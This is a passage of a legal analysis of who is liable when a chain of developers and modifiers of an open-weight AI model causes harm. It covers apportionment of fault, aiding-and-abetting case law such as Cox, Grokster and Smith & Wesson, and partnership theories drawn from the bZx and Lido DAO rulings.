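| Alder | 10% | $100,000 | Yes |
| Bo | 20% | $200,000 | No |
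| Dev | 5% | $50,000 | No |
| Cleo | 15% | $150,000 | No |
| Erin | 0% | $0 | Makes no difference |
| Fenn | 50% | $500,000 | Yes |

Under several liability, Alder pays $100,000 and Fenn pays $500,000. The user receives $600,000 and bears the remaining $400,000.

Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $1 million from either Alder or Fenn, and that choice determines how much each company finally bears. If Alder pays, it can recover $500,000 from Fenn but nothing from the three missing modifiers, so it bears $500,000, five times its share. If Fenn pays, it recovers $100,000 from Alder and bears $900,000.

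Some states avoid this by reallocating the missing people's shares among those who can pay. Alder's and Fenn's shares are in a ratio of 1 to 5, so Alder takes on one sixth of the missing $400,000 and Fenn takes on five sixths:

| Rule | Alder pays | Fenn pays | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, if the user collects from Alder | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
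| Joint and several, if the user collects from Fenn | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1 million |
| Joint and several with reallocation | $166,667 | $833,333 | $1 million |

If Fenn is bankrupt and has no insurance, only Alder can pay. Under several liability, the user receives $100,000 and bears the remaining $900,000 of the loss. Under joint and several liability, Alder pays the full $1 million, ten times its share, and reallocation makes no difference because there is nobody else to share the cost.

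Many states use a compromise. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the full damages only if its share of fault is greater than 50%. Fenn's share is exactly 50%, so the user would collect $600,000. If the jury moved one percentage point from Bo to Fenn, Fenn would owe the full $1 million.

In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. Suppose $600,000 of the user's loss is economic. With Fenn bankrupt, Alder would owe all of that plus 10% of the other $400,000, for a total of $640,000.

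How the loss is divided also depends on whether the jury may assign fault to people who are not in court. If it may, Alder and Fenn both have a reason to blame Bo, who is absent. Under several liability, every ten percentage points of fault they move onto Bo costs the user $100,000. If the jury may compare only the parties in court, and it keeps Alder's and Fenn's fault in the same ratio, Alder pays $166,667 and Fenn pays $833,333, even under several liability.

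Alder can reasonably object that joint liability makes it pay for the acts of strangers it could not control, and that fear of this liability might discourage companies from publishing models. The user can answer that someone must bear the missing shares, and that the injured person was the only one who did nothing wrong. Reallocation seems fairer than letting the user's choice decide who pays, but it does not help Alder when Fenn is bankrupt.

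The liability rule also affects how Fenn chooses a model. Under several liability, Fenn has little financial reason to prefer an identifiable, insured supplier. Under joint liability, an anonymous supplier is a risk because Fenn may never recover that supplier's share. This difference grows with the number of anonymous modifiers in the chain.

These rules apply to contributors who acted separately. Under different rules, someone who joined a common plan or was a partner in a business can be liable for the whole loss.

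The result can also change when the harm is deliberate. Under the Restatement on apportionment, a developer at fault for failing to protect people from a specific kind of deliberate wrong is jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share. Suppose a jury assigns 95% of the fault to the person who tuned the image model and 5% to its first developer. If the developer owed the victim a duty to guard against that misuse and the tuner has disappeared, the developer could have to pay all the damages.

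## Common plans and knowing help

When two people act together and someone is hurt, each may have to pay for what the other did. American lawyers call this concerted action, and courts usually take the rules from § 876 of the second Restatement of Torts.

Section 876(a) covers people who carry out a common design. The standard example is a street race in which one of two drivers hits a pedestrian. The other driver is liable too, although that car touched nobody, because both had agreed to race. They need not have said a word to each other. Section 876(b) covers someone who knows that another person is breaching a duty and gives that person substantial help or encouragement, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. The breach can be ordinary carelessness, so a passenger who urges a driver to speed may be liable for the crash. (Section 876(c), on helpers who also breach a duty of their own to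 the victim, largely overlaps with negligence.)

Concerted action requires a wrong, and either an agreement to take part in it or knowledge of it. A person can be negligent without knowing that anyone else is doing wrong, so Cleo can be negligent without ever having heard of Fenn. Partnership doesn't require a wrongful plan, because partners are liable for the debts of even an honest business.

Someone who knowingly helps with one wrong can be liable for another that foreseeably follows from it. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), Linda Hamilton lived with the burglar Bernard Welch, kept his accounts and typed letters to the people who bought his stolen goods. Welch killed a doctor who surprised him during a burglary. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she was not there and had not known of any plan to kill, because she knew she was helping an illegal business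 and violence is a foreseeable part of burglary. The court considered the kind of wrong she assisted, how much and how long she helped, whether she was present, her relationship with Welch and her state of mind.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed liability for helping

*Twitter v. Taamneh* arose from an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of someone killed there sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to international terrorism. Congress had pointed to *Halberstam* as the model for such claims. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Supreme Court thought that applying *Halberstam*'s test rigidly might not work for internet platforms, so it looked for the test's central idea instead. The Court settled on a standard of "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's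 wrongdoing", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

The plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms promoted some of the posts. The Court still ordered the claim dismissed, because the companies had treated ISIS supporters like their other users. It also considered knowledge and help together, so the less help someone gave, the stronger the evidence of a guilty mind must be to hold them liable.

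The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to a release chain because the guns passed through several sellers. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, which sold to wholesale distributors, which sold to dealers. Some dealers sold illegally to people who supplied Mexican drug cartels, and Mexico said the manufacturers knew this and kept selling. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting usually requires an act rather than a failure to act, and it usually concerns a specific wrong. Someone accused of aiding a whole category of wrongs must have taken part in a correspondingly pervasive way. A merchant who sells to the public is not liable just for knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

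Mexico had not named the dealers who broke the law. Its complaint cited a newspaper list of the 12 dealers whose guns had turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, but the newspaper had warned that a dealer might be on the list because it sold a lot of guns or was near the border. A list of the models used to make the largest number of abusive pictures would have the same flaw, since it might just show which models are popular.

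The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which it had upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which over a year was at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts, pressed him to buy and kept selling to him after federal officials warned it that doctors were using it as an illegal source.

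### Cox and Grokster

In copyright law, liability for helping someone infringe is called contributory infringement. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, they had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. They said Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

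In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had neither induced its users' infringement nor tailored its service to it.

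All nine justices ruled for Cox, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to limiting the proof to those two ways. She pointed out that a provider could now safely sell a connection to someone who said that a rival had cut them off after years of piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Cox would still have won under that rule, because each notice identified a connection and not the person using it, who could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

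In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks the Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected the older standard, which asked whether a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Cotropia and Gibson's *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026) argues that the majority misdescribed earlier cases and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that the ruling will generally make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement.

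In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a jury could find two companies liable for inducing copyright infringement by giving away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Lower courts had ruled for the companies, partly because they ran no central index of the files and could not see what any particular user was copying. But the companies had advertised to people who used an earlier service for illegal copying, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more when people used the software more. The lack of filters would not have been enough without the other evidence.

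The companies in *Grokster* lost control of their software once people downloaded it, much as Alder did with its model. This did not protect them, because the case against them was based on what they had encouraged people to do.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Artists have made the same kind of claim about Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI and others in January 2023, and more artists joined later. One of their claims is that Stability induced copyright infringement by distributing the model to people who then used it to copy protected work.

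Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss that claim in August 2024. He found it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement, partly because its chief executive had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. He also allowed an inducement claim against Runway, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024).

Stability had argued that the artists were really accusing it of direct infringement, which means distributing copies itself. Judge Orrick answered, in a passage Barry Sookman (2024) quotes, that this depends on how the model works and how people other than Stability use it. He left the question for summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the summary judgment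 hearing is set for 29 September 2027. There is no trial date, and the copyright claims continue against all four defendants: Stability, Runway, Midjourney and DeviantArt.

The inducement claim has survived, but no court has tested the evidence, and Orrick ruled before *Cox*. Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses, so the artists will probably have to prove that Stability actively encouraged copying. A boast about what a model can do is some evidence of that, though weaker than Grokster's advertising. The direct claim doesn't depend on *Cox*, because it rests on the theory that the weights themselves are copies. The judge in *Getty* rejected that theory under English law.

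Film studios and Midjourney are already arguing over what *Cox* means for image generators. Midjourney says the studios have no evidence that it encouraged users to infringe (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Another suit, over about 104,000 car photographs, names the model host Hugging Face as a defendant. In October, the other defendants asked the court to dismiss that suit (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)).

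### A working test

The rulings depend mainly on how specific the defendant's knowledge was, how directly the defendant helped, and whether the defendant offered everyone the same thing or tailored its help to the wrongdoing.

| Case | What the defendant knew | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales* | One named doctor was buying far too much morphine | Gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more | Conviction upheld |
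| *Grokster* | Many users were copying illegally, though not who or when | Promoted the software for that use | A jury could find it liable |
| *Taamneh* | ISIS supporters were among its users | Served them like everyone else | Not liable |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Some unidentified dealers broke the law | Sold to independent distributors | Not liable |
| *Cox* | Which connections people used to infringe | Kept supplying them | Not liable |

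*Grokster* shows that a defendant who promotes a wrong can be liable without knowing who will commit it. The defendants in *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* had not encouraged the wrong, and what they knew was not enough to make them liable.

None of the recent rulings directly controls an ordinary injury claim. *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* applied federal criminal law, and *Cox* is about copyright. State courts decide what § 876 means in their own states, and could accept knowledge where the Supreme Court wanted something closer to a shared purpose. They are still likely to look to *Taamneh*, because it drew on the same common law. Aiding-and-abetting liability also appeals to some regulators. A commissioner who dissented in the Ooki matter preferred it to treating a DAO's voters as a group.

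### The dangerous dose

Nothing in Alder's chain looks like a common design. Bo and Dev never communicated, Cleo asked neither of them for anything, and Fenn simply found Erin's file. The user probably could not prove a common design by showing that they all skipped the same tests. Judith Sindell made a similar argument about the DES manufacturers, which had relied on one another's testing and marketing methods. The California court held that this was not concerted action, because companies in an industry often imitate one another without agreeing to do anything wrong. Even if everyone accepted Alder's licence, that would not supply such an agreement, because its terms only let them alter a model, which is lawful.

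Knowing help also fails as a basis for liability, because none of them knew that anyone else was being careless. Suppose instead that Fenn had emailed Erin to say it would launch a health app without testing it, and had asked for a smaller file that would run on its servers. If Erin then made the file for Fenn, Erin would be helping while knowing who was being careless and how. If a court found this help substantial, Erin could be jointly liable for Fenn's $500,000 share even in a state that otherwise uses several liability, because many states make an exception for people who act in concert. Erin could owe this money even if the compression made none of the answers worse.

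### The image model

When someone tunes an image model to make sexual pictures of real people, at least that person intends a wrong. Liability for aiding and abetting still requires someone to commit the wrong, and states differ on whether making such a picture without publishing it is a civil wrong.

A person who tunes the model and also makes and publishes the pictures can be liable without § 876. If they only publish the model and others use it, they are a very direct helper. A tuner who trained it on photographs of a particular woman knows who the victim will be, but one whose model works on anyone's photograph may know neither the victims nor the users. *Smith & Wesson* allows liability for aiding a broad category of wrongs when the help is pervasive and culpable enough, and a model built for abuse, with hardly any innocent use, seems a good candidate. It would probably also count as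 tailored to the wrong if a court borrowed the test from *Cox*.

Someone who publishes a guide to using the model on real people may be liable even without contributing any software, because § 876(b) covers encouragement as well as help, and the *Grokster* Court cited instructing people how to infringe as an example of inducement. A researcher who explains the same method to help hosts detect such models has a different purpose, and nothing in *Grokster* would make that researcher liable.

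Suppose a third person merges the tuned model with a portrait model because the tuned one is good at lighting, with no idea what it was made for. This person has not knowingly helped anyone, even if abusers later use the merged model. They may have been negligent if they didn't read the description on the model's page. Their fault goes beyond negligence only if they suspected the truth and took care not to confirm it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court treated such wilful blindness as knowledge. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

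### Publishing to everyone, and being told of misuse

The first developer of the image model can argue in defence that publishing a file to everyone helps no one in particular. A version of this argument came up in the prosecution of Roman Storm, who helped build a cryptocurrency privacy tool.

Suppose 10,000 people download the model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one will misuse it is over 99.99%, yet the developer has no reason to suspect any particular person. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor cites the common-law rule that people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. If that rule applied to all the downloads taken together, the developer would have intended the misuse. A shop that sold enough kitchen knives would likewise have intended their misuse. The third Restatement avoids this result by suggesting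 that courts apply the rule only when the near-certain harm is to a particular victim or a small group of people. *Smith & Wesson*'s point about ordinary merchants leads to much the same result.

The defence is much weaker for someone who publishes to help wrongdoers. In the early 1980s, Paladin Press published a manual for contract killers, and in 1993 a man followed its instructions to murder three people. Paladin had sold the book to the general public and had never heard of him, but for the purposes of the lawsuit it conceded that it had intended to attract and assist criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that free speech rights did not protect Paladin from a claim for aiding and abetting murder. Similarly, a developer who advertised a model for abuse could not avoid liability by offering it to everyone.

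Most developers would never do that, so victims will rely more on notice. If victims keep telling the developer what people are doing with the model, the developer's general knowledge may become specific, depending on what the messages contain. Five hundred complaints about different pictures, with no sign of who made them, give the developer little more knowledge than Cox had. The developer learns more from five complaints about one account, especially if that account pays to run the model on the developer's servers.

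Even then, the developer must do something to help after it learns of the misuse. It cannot recall the weights that the abuser has already downloaded, and its original release was not knowing help if it knew nothing at the time. Victims could argue that every later download from its page is a new act. The developer would compare itself to the companies in *Taamneh*, which merely left a general service running. A court might well agree with the developer about its download page, but the argument is harder to make about an account it could close. (A host may be able to take down the abusive version itself, so notice raises different questions there.)

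The law is unsettled on whether knowing that a particular recipient will do harm is enough for liability. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. That person could be liable without wanting the shooting. But in *Smith & Wesson*, the Court doubted that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms as everyone else could amount to aiding and abetting without something more. *Direct Sales* doesn't resolve this, because the pharmacy had both a warning and a special relationship with the doctor. Notice therefore helps victims most when the developer then gives the abuser special treatment, such as discounts or technical support.

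A pending class action tests some of these points. The suit accuses SpaceXAI and Stability AI of letting people use their tools to make sexual images of children (Michigan Public, July 2026). Three teenagers in Tennessee say that the app used against them relied on Stability's models. They also say that Stability could have restricted its models' ability to make such images but chose not to in its more recent releases, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. CyberScoop reports an allegation that Stability knew the training data contained such images when it released its first version. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser's account of the complaint, Stability later removed stronger restrictions because the version with them was less popular.

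No court has found any of this to be true. If it is, the claim is stronger than one based only on failing to add a safeguard, because removing one is an act. Stability could reply that many adults wanted fewer restrictions for lawful pictures, much as the gun manufacturers said that law-abiding people bought the rifles the cartels liked. The plaintiffs would then need evidence that Stability meant to help abusers, not just that it wanted more users.

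People harmed by a model would not have to prove that its developer meant to help anyone do wrong if they sued for negligence. Mexico's basic complaint against gun manufacturers was also that they had been careless, but a 2005 federal statute protects gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to allege that they had knowingly broken the law. No comparable federal statute protects developers of open-weight models. A developer that ignores repeated warnings and publishes a new version without safeguards may therefore be liable for negligence even if it did not knowingly help anyone cause harm.

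## When contributors are partners

Partners are liable for the debts of their business, including what it owes to people it carelessly injures. If Bo, Dev and Cleo were partners, the injured user could collect the full amount from any partner they can find, even if nobody ever learns who Bo is.

### What makes a partnership

A general partnership is the default form of business with more than one owner, and people can start one without registering anything or signing a contract. Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a model statute. Under § 202, people form a partnership when they associate to "carry on as co-owners a business for profit", whether or not they intend to form one (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, *Formation of partnership*).

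An association needs at least two persons, and companies count as persons. They have to agree to join together, but the agreement can be spoken or implied by their behavior.

The official comment to § 202, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish the Uniform Partnership Act*, defines a business as a series of acts directed toward an end, so passive co-ownership of property does not count as carrying on a business. Two sisters who inherit a flat and split the rent are not partners for that reason alone, but they probably are if they run the flat as a guest house.

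A partner, unlike an employee, co-owns the business and therefore has control over it. According to the comment in the Maine Legislature's text, each partner has the power of ultimate control. California courts are less demanding. They ask whether each person has a right to take part in management, and accept that partners may leave most decisions to one of them.

The business must also aim to make a profit, even if it never does. How people divide the money is evidence of whether they co-own the business. The law presumes that anyone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the money was payment for something else, such as wages, rent, a contractor's work or interest on a loan. Receiving a share of gross income, before expenses, does not create this presumption.

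To become partners, people only have to intend to run a business together, even if they don't think of themselves as partners or have said they don't want to be. In *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), two friends agreed to start a nail-polish company without settling how to split the profits. The company became the cosmetics brand Urban Decay, and a California appeals court upheld a jury's finding that the two were partners. The label doesn't decide the matter, because people could then keep the profits of a shared business and avoid its debts by calling it something else. They can avoid partnership by forming a company, because § 202(b) excludes associations formed under other statutes.

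### Why one partner can owe everything

Under § 301 of the Act, each partner is an agent of the partnership. If Bo rented computers for the group's usual business, the partnership would owe the bill, unless Bo had no authority to rent them and the supplier knew it. The partnership is also liable when a partner carelessly injures someone in the ordinary course of business. Section 306 makes every partner jointly and severally liable for what the partnership owes.

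In the earlier example, everyone acted separately and Dev's share of the $1 million loss was $50,000. If Dev, Bo and Cleo were partners and all the carelessness was part of their business, Dev could owe their combined share of $400,000. The usual justification is that partners share the gains and can supervise one another, while an outsider cannot see how they divided the work.

The Act sets some limits on partners' personal liability. A creditor generally has to use up the partnership's assets before taking a partner's. A new partner is not personally liable for what the partnership already owed, but can lose any money they put into the business. Partners can also register as a limited liability partnership, which protects their personal assets from the partnership's debts, but people who don't know they are partners are unlikely to do that.

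### Sarcuni v. bZx DAO

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California issued what was apparently the first American ruling on whether a DAO's members could be liable as partners. The bZx protocol let people lend cryptocurrency and trade with borrowed money. A company, bZeroX LLC, controlled it until August 2021, then handed control to a DAO and dissolved. The protocol held $80 million at the time. Kyle Kistner, one of the founders, had said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do, because "we've given it all to the community".

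In November 2021, one of the protocol's developers opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. The document installed software that gave a hacker the developer's private key, the secret code needed to move cryptocurrency. That one key gave access to users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol ran on, and the hacker took about $55 million. The funds on the third were safe because the team had finished adding security measures there. The DAO's members approved a compensation plan, which the victims said would take thousands of years to repay them.

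Nineteen users, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued the DAO, the two founders, two of the founders' companies and two investors for negligence. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found that the DAO plausibly owed its users a duty of care and had breached it. Hackers had already struck three times in 2020, and the protocol's creators had told users they need never worry about hacking. The court then had to decide whether the defendants could be responsible for that carelessness.

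The defendants did not seem to dispute that the DAO was an association or that it ran a business for profit. They argued that holders of its BZRX token had too little control to be co-owners. The court disagreed, because holders could propose and vote on how to spend the treasury, whom to hire and what the organization's goals should be. They could also vote to pay the treasury out to themselves, much as a company pays dividends. The defendants objected that nobody had agreed to share losses, but under California law an agreement to share profits implies an agreement to share losses.

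The court concluded that, on the facts alleged, "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner". It then checked whether the complaint supported an inference that each defendant held tokens. It accepted that inference for the founders and investors, because they had allegedly taken part in decisions that only token holders could make. It dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, the company that allegedly operated the trading product at the time of the hack, because the complaint did not support the same inference. The court also dismissed bZeroX, which no longer existed by then, and one founder, Tom Bean, for reasons unrelated to partnership.

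This approach is easy to apply but harsh. Someone who held a single token and never voted could in principle owe $55 million, even though a company that ran the product escaped liability. A victim who held BZRX tokens would also have been a partner in the business that lost the money. The defendants called this approach a radical expansion of partnership law. The court replied that they could have registered the DAO as a limited liability company but chose not to.

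### Samuels v. Lido DAO

In a second California case, the court took a narrower view of who the partners are. Lido runs a service on the Ethereum blockchain, where people called validators check new transactions and earn rewards. A validator must deposit at least 32 units of Ether, Ethereum's currency, which were worth over $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools smaller amounts from many users, passes them to validators, and returns 90% of the rewards to the users. The validators get 5% and Lido keeps 5%, which came to roughly $50 million a year, according to the complaint.

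Lido's three founders created a billion governance tokens, called LDO. They put 36% in Lido's treasury and divided the rest among themselves and early investors. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of them on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued under a federal statute that lets buyers recover their losses from the seller of an unregistered security. The founders lived in remote or unknown places, so he also sued four American investment firms as Lido's partners.

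In November 2024, the judge, Vince Chhabria (2024), in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, let the claims against three of the firms go ahead:

| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Plausibly a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million, a tenth of the total | Guided its development, did research and wrote code | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Announced that it would take part in governance, and at least once gave its view on what Lido should focus on | Yes |
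| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Voted its tokens in favour of selling itself more, and said it looked forward to being more active | Yes, though a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | An unknown part of a 30 million token sale | None | No |

Lido had publicly named Robot Ventures a "strategic partner", and one of the firm's founders had praised Lido. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint did not allege that the firm had done or said anything about governing Lido. Samuels could bring the firm back into the case if evidence later showed that it had taken part in governance.

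The investors argued that each partner must have ultimate control of the business, which is close to the wording of the official comment. Chhabria found no such requirement in California law. The partnership as a whole must control the business, and each partner must have agreed to share in managing it. It also did not matter that Lido had never paid its token holders a profit, because profit-sharing is only evidence of a partnership and the founders had allegedly set out to make money.

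The investors also pointed out that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the existing partners, whereas anyone can buy LDO. But partners can agree to change this default consent rule. Chhabria thought it reasonable to infer that Lido's founders had done so, since Lido could only have worked as it did if they had set it up to let buyers take part.

Lido's defence was that it was not a partnership or any other legal entity. Someone had proposed on Lido DAO's forum that token holders appoint and fund a company called Dolphin to make this argument, and holders of 51.2 million tokens voted in favour, according to Lido DAO's *Snapshot vote ended*. Dolphin then told the court that Lido was only software that anyone could copy and run. Chhabria answered that Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy, and that they had a treasury, took votes and had hired more than 70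 employees. The vote to fund Dolphin also suggests that the token holders were acting as a group.

Chhabria was only deciding whether to dismiss the claims, so, like the judge in *Garcia*, he assumed the allegations were true. He did not decide whether any of the three firms was a partner. He said the partnership might consist only of the founders, or might include everyone who had ever voted or held a token. He also left open whether a firm could avoid liability for what Lido did before the firm joined.

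The case has moved slowly since then. Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports that in September 2025 the court refused to send the case to private arbitration because the request came only after months of litigation. A federal appeals court ruled similarly the following month in a separate suit against a DAO's investors. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Lido's investors were partners.

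### How much participation is enough

Some people in the industry read *Samuels* as a threat to almost anyone involved in a DAO. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which was a defendant in the case, wrote that "even posting in a forum" could now make a member liable for what other members do. The crypto news site DL News also quoted a commentator who thought this reaction was "overblown".

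Jennings seems to overstate what the ruling held. Andreessen Horowitz had allegedly spent $70 million on tokens and promised to help govern Lido, while the court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, which had also bought tokens. But *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, makes the argument more carefully. Chhabria described the investors as firms that took an active role in management "or intended to do so". A defendant cannot disprove its alleged intentions this early in a lawsuit, so a few enthusiastic sentences in a press release may be enough to keep it in the case. Many defendants then settle to avoid the cost of handing over documents and preparing for trial. The threat of unlimited liability can therefore cost them money even if no court finds them liable.

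In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a blog post on the ruling, Goldman asks how a court can separate partners from everyone else when every token carries a vote. The ruling doesn't really answer this. It refers in some places to the capacity to take part in management and in others to actual participation, and a large investor that never votes has only the capacity. Goldman also worries that someone who buys a token could take on the organization's old liabilities. The rule that protects new partners from earlier debts reduces that danger, but the buyer could still be liable for what happened after the purchase.

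There are still good reasons to look at active management. Section 202 is about people who carry on a business, and someone who buys a token and forgets about it isn't doing that. A passive holder also has little chance to prevent carelessness. If holding a token were enough, Samuels would have been a partner too, though he held only about one in every 7.6 million tokens. The defendants argued that he was a partner, hoping to show that he was as much to blame as they were. Chhabria rejected the argument because nothing suggested that Samuels had helped to run Lido.

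Both Goldman and Davis Wright Tremaine think the practical solution is to form a legal entity that limits its owners' liability. An investment firm can easily insist on one, but hobbyists who work on a model together are less likely to know they need it.

### Bo, Dev and Cleo as partners

The user's partnership claim against Bo, Dev and Cleo should fail on every element. The three never made an agreement, which rules out an association as well as a common design. Using the others' files didn't make Cleo their partner, just as cooking with a farmer's eggs doesn't make a café the farmer's partner. None of the three controlled the others' work. They all gave their work away, and Fenn shares neither the app's income nor its management with them.

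Co-owning the merged model would not make its contributors partners, because co-owning a file is no more a business than co-owning a flat. The user might argue that the model is common property because it contains everyone's work, but that is doubtful as a matter of copyright.

The user's case is weaker than the one against Robot Ventures, where Lido was plausibly a partnership and the question was whether one investor belonged to it. Bo, Dev and Cleo had no partnership to belong to. They also had no organization, whereas the founders of bZx and Lido had built organizations with treasuries, and both courts suspected that the founders had chosen the form partly to avoid liability.

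### Which changes would make them partners

Contributors are plausibly partners when they control a project together and intend to make money from it. A common name or payment to one of them would not be enough.

Suppose Bo, Dev and Cleo sell access to the merged model through a subscription service that brings in $10,000 a month and costs $4,000 a month to run. If they divide the $6,000 profit equally, each receives $2,000 and the law presumes that they are partners. If each instead takes 15% of the gross income, or $1,500, that presumption doesn't arise.

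They could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that Cleo owns and runs the service alone and pays Bo and Dev a share of the profits for technical work as contractors. But if all three have a say over prices and updates, a court would probably find a partnership. It would still have to decide whether the injury arose from the partnership's business. If Fenn was a subscriber, it clearly did. If Cleo published the merged model alone a year before the service began, the later partnership should not be liable for that release.

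**A jointly run brand.** Suppose the contributors charge nothing but publish under one name, share a page on Hugging Face, and decide together which merges to release. They have an association and joint control, but no business for profit. Donations that only cover their computing costs would probably not change this. It would be different if they were giving the model away to attract customers for a paid version they planned to launch together, since a business can aim at profit long before it earns any.

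If the contributors had no profit motive, the user would have to argue that they are an unincorporated association, which is how a federal regulator treated bZx's successor in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. The shared name might also make someone liable who only appeared to be a partner. Under § 308 of the Act, a person who lets others present them as a partner can owe money to anyone who relied on that when dealing with the business. Fenn might have relied on the brand when it chose the model, but the app's user had probably never heard of the brand.

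**A token-governed training project.** Suppose Bo starts a project that sells a million tokens to pay for training a new model. Holders vote on what data to use and when to publish. The project charges companies for access and keeps the income in a treasury, which the holders can vote to distribute. This variation is the closest of the four to Lido and the most likely to be a partnership.

The list of partners would differ under the two California rulings. Say Bo holds 200,000 tokens and writes most of the proposals, while Dev bought ten tokens and has never voted. Under *Sarcuni*, both are partners. Under *Samuels*, Bo probably is and Dev probably isn't. Cleo, who rents computers to the project at a fixed hourly price and holds no tokens, is a supplier under either ruling, even though the model couldn't exist without her machines.

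Liability would also depend on when someone joined. For example, the project might carelessly publish the model in March, Erin might buy a large stake and begin voting in June, and the model's bad advice might injure someone in September. Section 306(b) protects Erin from obligations that the partnership incurred before she joined. She would say that the partnership incurred this obligation when it carelessly released the model in March, and the injured person would say that it incurred none until the injury in September. The section's wording does not settle who is right, and a model can stay in use for years after its release.

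**A consortium of firms.** Suppose Alder trains its model with two other companies. If they split the computing bill and each uses the model in its own products, they share a cost but don't carry on a business together. If they sell access to the model jointly and divide the profits, they are probably partners, and Alder could have to pay for another member's carelessness. Calling the arrangement a joint venture would not change this, because the official comment treats a joint venture as a partnership if it fits the definition. A clause denying that they are partners would be some evidence of what they agreed, but a court could still find a partnership if they behaved like co-owners.

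The companies could avoid this by forming a separate company to train and sell the model, as long as that company actually ran the business. Lido's founders had set up some legal entities, but these allegedly only operated a website, and the entities' own documents denied that they controlled the DAO. Chhabria did not accept the entities as a reason to dismiss the partnership claim.

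## When contributors are an unincorporated association

People who work together without seeking a profit are not partners, but the law may still treat them as one body. An unincorporated association is a group of people who join for a common purpose without forming a company. Many clubs, churches and campaign groups are unincorporated associations. If Bo, Dev and Cleo had formed one, the injured user could sue the association by name without finding out who Bo is.

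### What counts as an association

California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. Its courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires treating it as a legal entity, for instance because someone who dealt with it says it violated their rights. In *Barr v. United Methodist Church* (1979), residents of bankrupt retirement homes sued the church, which argued that it was a religious denomination with no legal existence of its own. A California appeals court let the suit continue because the church had a common name, a rulebook and a governing conference.

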